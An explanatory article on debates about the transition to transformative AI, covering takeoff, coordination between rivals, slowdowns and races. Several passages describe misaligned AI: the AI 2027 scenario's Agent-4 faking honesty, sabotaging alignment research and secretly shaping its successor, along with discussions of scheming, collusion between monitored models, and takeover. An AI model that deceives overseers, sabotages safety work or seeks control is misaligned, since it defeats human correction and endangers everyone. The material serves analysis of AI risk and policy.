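# Naive optimism and naive pessimism about the transition to transformative AI

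## What is meant by a smooth transition, a halt and a race

Naive optimism and naive pessimism are two ways of reasoning about what happens when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Naive optimists assume that companies, governments and the public will adapt to AI much as they adapted to earlier technologies. Naive pessimists assume that rival companies and countries will race to build it and cannot agree to slow down. Critics of both object that each side assumes an answer to whether AI developers and states can coordinate, without arguing for it.

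### Transformative AI, takeoff and alignment

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky's 2016 post for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky listed three kinds of AI that would probably count: AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some world-changing technology; AI that could do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or that earn over half of the world's wages, for about what a human costs; and AI-based technology, such as surveillance or weapons, that was itself the main cause of such a change. None of these needs a humanlike mind, and excellence in a few fields could be enough. The term is therefore broader than *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that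 can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and broader still than *superintelligence*, which greatly exceeds people in virtually every field.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most readers underestimated the definition of transformative AI because it sounds like a "fourth industrial revolution", a term that usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. In his charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

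A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one many years, though writers set different thresholds and so often misunderstand one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two well-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades to centuries and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That growth would still be extremely rapid by historical standards, so someone who expects a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can also expect a very rough decade.

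An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research, faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as compressing years of advances into months or less. Advances in hardware, software or both could drive it, but the paper concentrates on software, partly because the feedback there is faster. Developers can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. The chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI are called *compute*. In December 2026, part of the feedback loop is already running. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and at Anthropic, one of these companies, the share of research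 and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as *aligned* to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and *misaligned* if it pursues unintended ones. Developers have *control* of a system if they can reliably predict and steer its behaviour. They might keep control of a misaligned system by surrounding it with enough safeguards. People who worry about alignment most fear a *misaligned takeover*, in which AI systems with goals that people did not intend gain lasting control over human affairs.

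### The options

In a *smooth transition*, transformative AI arrives gradually enough for ordinary institutions, such as regulators, courts and the AI companies themselves, to correct problems as they appear. A transition can be smooth even if many things go wrong, provided there is time to fix them.

A *halt* is an enforced worldwide stop to the development of more capable AI, with no end date. In a milder *negotiated slowdown*, states agree that development will continue at a limited pace and under inspection. People use "pause" for either. The good pause described in Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* is a negotiated slowdown, in which the United States and China monitor each other's data centres and hold training to a rate that lets researchers test each generation of AI thoroughly before release. Alexander is less hopeful about a full stop, because technical progress would eventually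 make it too easy for small groups outside either country's control to race ahead.

AI can be slowed down without a treaty. The ways included in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) are a general fall in funding, a shift of effort towards less risky research, and a decision by researchers not to work on certain kinds of system until they can be confident the systems are safe.

A *race* is development at close to full speed because each developer or state fears that another will overtake it. The word describes behaviour, so the claim that racing benefits the racers needs a separate defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use "AGI Racing" to name the view that it is in the self-interest of the major players, especially powerful nations, to speed up and build AGI before their competitors can. They reject this view, partly because they doubt that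 winning would bring complete domination over the losers. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that the companies are going fast and say they are racing, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even selfishly. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that the assumptions that might move the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race could start a war, since an adversary who shares those assumptions has reason to fear losing.

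### Three questions that "optimist" and "pessimist" blur

Calling someone an optimist about AI can mean that they believe AI will improve quickly, that people will be able to control it, or that developers and states will coordinate. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) points out in *On optimism and pessimism* that "techno-optimism" sometimes means only the belief that technology will develop rapidly, so the term can apply to a person who expects AI to destroy humanity within ten years.

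The speed of a transition depends on both how fast AI improves and how fast the economy adopts it, and AI can improve quickly in the laboratory while adoption is slow. Sarma and colleagues describe a group of "economic skeptics", citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who can accept rapid technical progress and still expect regulation, reorganisation and public resistance to delay its effects. Alexander's estimates also imply that superhuman AI will probably exist before offices have finished adopting human-level AI. Starting from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, Alexander gives even odds that AI will outdo the top human geniuses in most fields within four years, and even odds that it will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten.

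Researchers disagree enormously about how hard it will be to control AI. Häggström reproduces a scale by Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic, on which solving alignment could be trivial, as hard as the steam engine, the Apollo project or the famous open mathematical problem P versus NP, or impossible. Olah advised spreading one's belief over the whole scale and then working to narrow it. Experiments have not narrowed it much. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of behaviour such as deception and self-preservation in AI systems from before mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than a probability. It means that the evidence points towards the risk but comes from artificial settings.

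Whether developers and states can coordinate is a question about people. It depends on whether they would agree to hold back, whether each could check that the others were doing so (*verification*), and whether they would keep to the agreement when tempted to cheat.

The three answers affect one another. Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion would leave less time to coordinate, and Alexander expects longer timelines to make both an agreement and successful alignment work more likely. But answering one question does not settle the others, and people in the debate combine the answers in quite different ways.

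| Position | How fast will AI improve? | How hard is control? | Can rivals coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a smooth transition | Slowly enough, at least in its effects, for society to adapt | Manageable, by correcting faults as they appear | Ordinary rules and incentives are enough |
| Calls for a halt (Yudkowsky) | Fast | Extremely hard | Hard, but worth attempting |
| Calls for racing (Aschenbrenner) | Fast | Solvable | No, unless one side is strong enough to compel the other |
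| Supports a slowdown (Alexander) | Even odds of AGI by 2034 | 20% chance that the first AIs powerful enough to eliminate humanity want to | 40% chance of a sound US–China agreement before that point |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to found the study of alignment, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead, hold nearly opposite views on control and coordination. Häggström describes Aschenbrenner as optimistic about alignment and extremely pessimistic about coordination. He describes Yudkowsky as pessimistic about both in 2022, but somewhat less pessimistic about coordination after public debate about AI risk shifted in early 2023. Halt advocates are therefore "hopeful about treaties" only in a relative sense, since they may think a treaty is unlikely but still more likely than a technical solution in time.

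The two answers so often point in opposite directions because, as Häggström observes, pessimism about alignment is a reason to try harder at coordination, and vice versa. Someone who despairs of both has little left to recommend. That ought to make a reader slightly wary, since anyone who is sure that one will fail has a motive to believe that the other can succeed.

### The two-sided critique

The critique concerns coordination. A naive pessimist treats failure to coordinate as unavoidable and asks only who should win the race or how soon disaster will come. A naive optimist assumes either that coordination is unnecessary, because AI will arrive slowly and its developers will fix problems as they arise, or that it will happen automatically, because governments will certainly act once the danger is clear. These views are called naive because they assume their premise without arguing for it,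 whether or not their conclusions are right. Someone who concludes that no treaty will hold, or that none will be needed, is not naive in this sense if they give reasons that others can examine.

This critique has no canonical statement. Several authors have made parts of it, but most argue against only one of the two camps.

The literature deals more explicitly with pessimists than with optimists. Häggström argues that pessimism about coordination can bring about what it predicts. A participant in a race has reason to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same, and a widespread belief that nobody will hold back removes that reason. Häggström thinks pessimism about alignment does less of this damage, because researchers would keep working on such an interesting problem even if its prospects looked grim. The argument about coordination is strong if AI development is an assurance game,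 in which each side prefers to cooperate once it is confident enough that the other will. It is much weaker if AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Häggström's target is also *undue* pessimism, and a well-founded belief that a rival will cheat is not a mistake just because it discourages people.

Grace had made a different complaint in 2022, about double standards. People worried about extinction from AI had spent a decade and a half on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet many of the same people dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious to think about. Grace also suspected that people treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay, and a rule that some project might evade as worthless. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026)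 turns the complaint into a challenge. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, four of the people leading the race, say that AI is a huge danger to humanity, and Grace asks what exactly would stop them if they decided together to pause. It is fair to expect people who think a pause is infeasible to answer this. But people who think it is feasible still have to show how it would work, and Grace's suggestion that such capable people could surely work out verification and policing is close to the assumption that a naive optimist makes.

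*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the kind of argument that a pessimist who accepts the burden of proof can offer. It argues that no global authority could enforce an agreement, that developers can copy software and train it in secret, that nobody may know which abilities are dangerous until someone has built them, and that each party has more incentive to defect once the others show restraint. It also concedes that the outcome in formal models of a race depends on the parameters. Any of these claims could be wrong, and a critic can identify which ones are and explain why.

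The most useful arguments against optimists come from writers on the speed of AI progress. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare their responses in advance. If they are right, an optimist who counts on adaptation has to say who is preparing for it. The belief that governments will act once they are frightened depends on a *warning shot*, a visible AI incident short of catastrophe that could prompt action. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that one will happen before AI becomes too powerful to stop, even counting near-disasters that scare people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. That is one person's guess, but a figure near 100% seems hard to justify.

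A careful optimist can point to the obstacles to adoption that Sarma and colleagues list, including liability, regulatory approval and the slow reorganisation of firms. These are real reasons to expect time for correction. But they mainly affect how AI spreads through the economy, and an intelligence explosion could start and finish inside a few laboratories before outsiders noticed. So the optimist needs either to argue that progress in the laboratories will be gradual too, or to explain how institutions would find out and respond if it were not.

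In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, the engineer Eric Drexler objects to being either hopeful or gloomy. Drexler writes that estimating odds is for spectators, while participants should compare options and work backwards from success to what it requires. This approach helps correct both kinds of naivety, because a person who works backwards has to ask what an agreement would need instead of guessing whether one will appear. But Drexler then says that planning must assume one kind of success, steerable superintelligence, arguing that nothing else matters without it. The comparison therefore leaves out not building superintelligence, the option that advocates of a halt most want people to consider.

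## The case for expecting a smooth transition

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest case for expecting a smooth transition. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. Unlike people who expect a fast takeoff, they expect the change to take decades and think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as a median outcome, not a certainty.

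### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor split what people loosely call AI progress into stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods, such as a code editor built on a language model. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, often while firms, laws and habits change to accommodate it. Inventions and innovations don't affect the economy much until people change how they work, and different factors limit the speed of each stage.

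Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-records company Epic developed a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so that signal could not help doctors who had not yet spotted the problem.

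Organisations also take a long time to restructure. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little from just switching to electricity. The gains came when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use amounted to at most 3.5% of working hours.

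The outside world also limits how fast AI can learn. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, which it could do freely because losing a simulated game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of road testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many valuable applications to resemble driving more than chess, because much of what organisations know is unwritten and societies will not let AI developers run unlimited experiments on medicine or economic policy.

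Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think the benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. Their argument depends heavily on this premise, which lets them treat progress inside the laboratories as a side issue.

The economic half of the argument has held up fairly well. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic argument in May 2026, when American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. Programming is a harder test, because AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observed that these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately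 faster. But a stable labour market is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion inside AI laboratories.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The project also wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of a fast takeoff. The comparison with electricity does seem weakest where AI could handle its own adoption. A capable AI agent might redesign an office to make use of AI, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. Unwritten knowledge and regulation would still slow that agent, but perhaps not by decades.

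### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

*Non-proliferation* policies limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls on chips, licences for developers, and bans on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. With limited exceptions, Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies make AI more dangerous in the long run. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. The policies would also leave society relying on a few models and companies. Applications built on the same model share its weaknesses. Computer worms spread easily in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

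Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. In cybersecurity this means finding and patching flaws before attackers use them. Against biological weapons it means controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker had advice from an AI. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would be useful under almost any view of AI's future. Other measures they favour, such as releasing open-weight models and encouraging competition, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They acknowledge this, and advise governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

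Their 2026 essay separates the argument about jobs from the argument about misuse, which readers often merge. Slow diffusion explains why AI will not suddenly replace workers, but it offers no protection from criminals, who can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore do not expect the transition to be "smooth by default". Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk.

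They still think restrictions would gain very little time. Nuclear non-proliferation was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. They estimate that publicly available capabilities lag the most advanced ones by a few months at most. Alexander's negotiated slowdown, by contrast, depends on data centres being conspicuous enough for rival governments to monitor.

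Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge why governments have neglected resilience. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and decades of accumulated procedure and veto points have made the American government bad at all of these. Restricting a few AI companies by executive order is much easier. This weakens the hope that a smooth transition will spare governments from having to coordinate. Resilience needs no treaty with a rival power, but it requires more organisations within a country to act than a restriction would.

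### The gentle singularity and learning by release

Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion from nearly opposite premises in *The Gentle Singularity*. He thinks takeoff has already begun. Researchers use AI to build better AI, which he calls a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement (AI improving its own successors). They may soon do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Automated factories could build more robots, which could build more factories and data centres.

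Altman calls the singularity gentle because of how people will experience it. People who are amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon wonder when it will write a good novel. He describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead of us and flat behind us. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to become rich enough to try policies it could not afford before. He recommends solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controls too much of it.

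However, people can get used to a change without being able to correct it. Elections, court cases and new laws take roughly as long as they did before, so even smooth progress can become too fast for them. The first step in the plan is also to solve alignment, the problem that most worries people who expect disaster. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) thanks Altman for his candour but accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default outcome is bad.

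*Iterative deployment* is a mechanism for a smooth transition that Altman mostly takes for granted in his essay. A developer releases a series of gradually more capable models to the public, so that users, researchers and regulators find problems while they are still small, and society learns from each release how to handle the next. Public use can reveal problems that developers miss. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations after its release, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

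The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, defends releasing advanced models to the public in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026). Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, and Barak prefers this to a world in which only governments and AI companies have advanced systems. Some people would reserve the most dangerous models for internal use and national security, but Barak replies that these are the riskiest uses, and that mistakes in a closed setting are more likely to go unnoticed than mistakes in front of millions of users. He also argues that a company that trusts its technology enough to let it train its own successor should be able to make a version that is safe for the public. Monitoring would also deter some misuse. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the only risk were a refusal, but might not if they feared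 that the attempt would expose the whole plan.

Learning by release works only if one model's problems resemble the next one's and early mistakes are small enough to survive. A system that behaved well until it had gained enough power would break both conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that AI helps developers detect deception as well as enabling it, that developers can examine a system's internals, and that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in minor ones. The last safeguard works against clumsy systems, such as a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, but it does much less against a system that can tell which decisions are minor and behave well only in those.

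### What the argument needs from coordination

A smooth transition is possible without a grand bargain between rivals, but it requires regulators to act in time, firms to keep their safeguards under competition, and AI inside the laboratories not to become far more capable than the AI the public sees.

Regulators may act in time, since they have caught up with new technologies before. After automated trading apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, new trading rules followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went worse. When a car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Some harms from AI will be easy to trace, like those from cars, and others will be hard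 to trace, like those from social media, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require transparency and gather evidence early.

They also concede that regulation could fail if people adopted AI too fast for regulators to respond. In 2025 they replied that they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Software engineering now looks like an exception, since in about a year many teams went from hoping that AI would write all their code to having it write nearly all of it. This matters because software engineering is a large part of building AI.

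Barak observes that governments moved quickly on COVID-19 and sluggishly on climate change, and that AI risk may turn out to be more like climate change, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". Barak uses the comparison to question whether a pause would give society useful time to adapt, but it is equally a problem for people who expect society to adapt without a pause.

One reason to expect a smooth transition is that firms may keep their safeguards even under competition. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often compete by cutting corners on safety, and cite the history of steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories. These races happened because other people bore the cost of accidents, and they ended once regulation made the companies pay. In self-driving cars, Waymo leads on safety and has prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to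 sell its self-driving unit. But four companies, counting Tesla, make a small sample, and the threat of losing a licence partly explains the outcome. The example supports the claim that regulated competition can be safe, but not the broader claim that competition will be safe.

When discussing competition between countries, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but they did not race to run dangerous power stations, because an accident would mostly harm their own people. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor see little motive for a country to let its hospitals or banks adopt AI recklessly. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and they note that the United States and China compete more over developing models than over adopting them. The comparison therefore does not cover the competition that people who fear a race have in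 mind. It also does not cover a misaligned takeover, whose damage would spread across borders.

**Laboratories that do not run ahead.** The public can see most of the risks of AI coming if they arise from public deployment, but laboratories also deploy models internally, where outsiders rarely observe them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its AI agents do three days of work for each day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). A month later, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described an account of such work at the leading companies as a rare look.

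Narayanan's position has become more explicitly conditional. The 2025 essay allowed that recursive self-improvement might be possible, but predicted that automation would rise gradually rather than in a single dramatic moment. In the July 2026 lecture, Narayanan defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example.

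In a September note, Narayanan argues that automated research need not produce such a break. Handing a task to AI is different from fully automating it, and even automating every task would leave the hard-to-specify work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next. People would do that work, which would slow research down but also keep it under their control. A fully closed loop, in which AI improved AI with no people involved, could upset this balance. Narayanan suggests regulating such loops rather than the amount of compute a developer uses, but expects outside bottlenecks to limit what even a closed loop could achieve.

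The proposal is more demanding than it sounds. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) endorses something close to it. OpenAI says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, but also lists an automated AI researcher among its goals. The people in the loop are there to slow self-improvement down, so a company that removed them might overtake the others. Each company would therefore need some assurance that its rivals were keeping theirs. If Narayanan is right about outside bottlenecks, the rule would be easier to keep because companies would gain less by cheating. If he is wrong, optimists need the same kind of agreement as everyone else.

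### A gradual transition that goes badly

Even if all of this goes well, a slow transition might end badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) grants that AI may advance in small steps, with no sudden jump in ability and no system that seizes power, but argues that people could still permanently lose control of their future.

The argument starts from the premise that large institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need people's cooperation. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and firms need workers and customers. A government that treats its people badly enough risks strikes, unrest and soldiers who refuse orders, and a firm that does so loses staff. Once AI can do the work more cheaply, these institutions can function without most people's cooperation, and that source of influence weakens.

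No one has to intend this. A firm that keeps human workers loses business to one that does not, and a state that restrains automation may fall behind its neighbours. The changes reinforce one another. Owners of automated firms can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which weakens the rules that might have protected everyone else, while a government that draws its revenue from those firms has less reason to listen to voters. Each step looks like ordinary adoption, so there may never be a clear warning, and the process also changes the institutions that were supposed to correct mistakes.

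Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding matter more than catastrophic misalignment. But they consider these harms unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and they do not expect human labour to become unnecessary. When a task is automated, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers came to monitor machines.

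This reply is convincing as long as supervision needs many people. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens if AI eventually becomes better and cheaper at supervision too, and healthy employment figures in 2026 cannot show what would happen then. However, people would keep their votes for some time after their labour lost its value, and could use them to protect their position. Kulveit and colleagues' objection is strongest if people lose influence so gradually that they do not act until their votes matter less.

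Barak's essay has arguments for both sides of this dispute. Barak doubts that a "permanent underclass" could last in a democracy, because many voters in both American parties dislike AI and governments would have to respond to widespread hardship. But Barak also warns that AI could weaken democracy itself. Human officials told to persecute a government's opponents can leak the order, resign or refuse, while AI tax inspectors would do none of these things. Barak proposes giving courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens strong AI of their own, so that oversight speeds up along with the rest of government.

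### How an optimist imagines failure

Barak thinks things will more likely than not go well, and wrote the essay to ask how they might go badly. The essay considers catastrophic misuse, misalignment, concentration of power and a shift in world power towards authoritarian states. Barak thinks the most likely failure is a "hot mess", a combination of lesser problems with no single cause, somewhat like the outbreak of the First World War.

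In one version, the public blames AI for job losses and opposition slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers, which widens inequality. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the American government panics and restricts all new models to laboratories and national security. Rumours spread about what those models can do. China stops releasing open-weight models and starts a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. The turning point is the American restriction, a safety measure that ends iterative deployment, so that neither the public nor China can see what is being built.

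Current models cheat, disobey and make things up, but Barak argues that their failures usually relate to the task they were given. Barak's confidence about misalignment rests on this claim, which researchers can test. With what Barak calls "bounded misalignment", a model might satisfy the letter of an instruction and ignore its purpose, but it does not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. As long as this holds, developers can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude. Barak cannot rule out that scheming will emerge in more capable models, and suggests monitoring throughout training to catch it early.

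When AI helps to build its successors, Barak expects misalignment to either grow or shrink with each generation, since staying the same would be a remarkable coincidence. Barak thinks developers can make it shrink through investment and careful work, without new discoveries, but says that this "remains to be seen", and so keeps a verified pause as an option, mainly to let safety research catch up. Barak is doubtful about the details of a pause, however. If it covered new models but not their sale, companies might compete even harder for customers before it ended, and inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable.

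## The case for expecting a fast transition that no one can steer

People who expect a fast transition think an intelligence explosion will compress many years of progress into about one, and they doubt that anyone will control where it leads. The leading developers are only months apart, so any that stops to check its systems will fall behind. The developers therefore keep using systems they do not understand or fully trust. Eventually either misaligned AI systems or the few people who command AI gain lasting control over everyone else.

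This argument depends on developers' fear of falling behind. If they could stop whenever they saw a warning sign, very rapid progress would be alarming, but they could still correct their mistakes. So the argument depends as much on a claim about how rivals behave as on claims about AI.

### A scenario worked out month by month

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, which tells this story in detail. They invented a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

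The scenario tracks AI's contribution to research with a *progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Assist researchers with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Build experiments almost as well as top human experts | 3 |
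| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with a few people adding ideas | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human at AI research | 50 |

The multiplier rises much more slowly than AI labour because it includes the time experiments take. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. Even so, OpenBrain makes a year's progress every week by September and has superintelligence by December.

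Such a pace could not last, but the pessimistic argument requires only a short burst. If human researchers would take another five to ten years to run out of improvements, a multiplier of 100 would shorten that to 18 to 37 days.

The dates are less certain than the format suggests. The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, and a few months after publication they pushed back their median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. They allowed a year for progress from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses people at everything, but thought it could be up to five times slower or faster. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, so a reader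 can doubt the story and still take its mechanism seriously.

That mechanism explains why a small lead could matter. DeepCent has far less compute than OpenBrain, but Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by late summer DeepCent is two months behind. A two-month lead is trivial in ordinary software, but at a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes more than eight years of ordinary progress in that time.

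In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and it rewarded answers that merely looked honest as much as honest ones, so Agent-4 learned to look honest. When an older model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment research, as if they had been sabotaging it. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial, and managers fear that a pause would let China take the lead. Then a whistleblower tells the press, the public is furious, and the decision passes to a committee of company managers and government officials.

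### Two endings from one vote

In the first ending the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5's advice is so good that officials come to rely on it. America and China let their AI systems direct a huge military build-up, and the systems then negotiate a peace treaty under which a single new AI will replace them both. The treaty, which people celebrate, is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. In 2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

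In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the links between copies of Agent-4, questions the copies separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the system down. It builds a replacement that reasons in English, so people can read its reasoning. The replacement has a multiplier of only about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. The President makes up for this by transferring most of the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

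Even in this hopeful version, few people steer the transition. The alignment team has to approve a superintelligence it can no longer check, knowing it has "just one shot". A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials then directs the AI, and within a few years a world government forms under obvious American control.

Neither ending includes an agreement between America and China to slow down while people still understand their own AI systems. American diplomats ignore China's overtures in August 2027. In the first ending, China's leader later offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause, and the President refuses because America is winning. In the second, both countries have worked on ways to enforce a deal, but neither trusts the other to be honest or wants to be seen giving in, so they do nothing.

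So coordination fails in this story mostly because the country that is ahead doesn't want it. That is a believable guess about how officials would behave, since a country has the least reason to accept limits when it expects to win, but a different President could choose differently. The scenario also lets the same committee vote either way, so it doesn't present the outcome as fixed.

The scenario also depends on the assumption that AI models will stop reasoning in words. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models begin to reason in long strings of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 says that if the AI systems that first automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

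Some readers think the scenario is already too hopeful. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes the race ending as the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. This criticism is unsurprising from people who think alignment is extremely hard, because the slowdown ending assumes that a few hundred researchers could solve it in a few months.

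### The same premise, opposite advice

*AI 2027* is a forecast of a world in which the leading powers don't cooperate, and its authors said their recommendations would be quite different from either ending. They concluded that someone should try to make those powers cooperate. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, a co-author, now backs a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

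Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from a very similar view of the transition. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), argues that the United States must reach superintelligence well before China.

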